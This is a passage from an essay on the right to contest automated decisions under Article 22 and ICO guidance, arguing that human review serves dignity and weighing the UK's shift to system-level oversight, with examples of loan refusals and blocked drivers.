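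An audit can also miss errors that only the person affected could point out. Suppose a thief took out loans in an applicant's name and never repaid them. The software refuses the applicant, and an auditor who reads the same file will probably agree. The mistake comes to light only if the applicant can explain it to someone. So accuracy alone is a reason to let people contest decisions.

The main reply, however, is to the first premise. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that contesting a decision serves a person's dignity as well as correcting errors. The text of Article 22 fits this argument, since it lets people express their point of view whether or not the decision was wrong. Verdier's remark about the Uber drivers rests on a similar idea, that a decision with major consequences for someone needs a person to look at it.

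On this view, an applicant who is refused a loan is entitled to put a case to somebody who can change the decision. Reducing the lender's error rate from 5% to even 0.1% would not give the applicant that chance. Similarly, most defendants would object to not being heard if a court decided cases from the file alone, even if it reached the right verdict 99 times in 100.

The ICO's impact assessment cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Some may fear mistakes and others may want a hearing. The figure doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't settle which purpose matters more.

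The third premise is the weakest legally. The ICO tests whether a person was involved in the particular decision, and it objects to spot checks regardless of how well they reduce errors. A company can't meet that test by achieving the rule's purpose another way. Legislators can change the test, and Britain has partly done so. It now lets companies replace advance review with system-level oversight in most cases, but they must still provide a person on request.

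That compromise is reasonable for decisions that a company can undo, such as a refused loan or a removed post, if the people affected learn about the decision and can easily ask for a person to review it. It works poorly when the harm is immediate. For example, a driver whose account is blocked for three weeks may miss a rent payment before winning the appeal.
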